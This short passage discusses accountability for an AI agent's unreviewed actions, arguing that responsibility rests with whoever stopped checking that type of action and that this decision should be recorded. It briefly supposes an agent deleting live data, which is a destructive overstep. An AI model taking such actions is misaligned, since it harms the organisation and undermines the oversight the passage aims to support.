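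When nobody approved an agent's action individually, the clearest human decision behind it was the earlier one to stop checking that type of action. The shop should therefore record who made that decision, what evidence they had and which configuration it covered. If the agent later deletes live data, the developer on call is responsible for how quickly the shop responded, and the person who granted the permission is responsible for whether the evidence was good enough.
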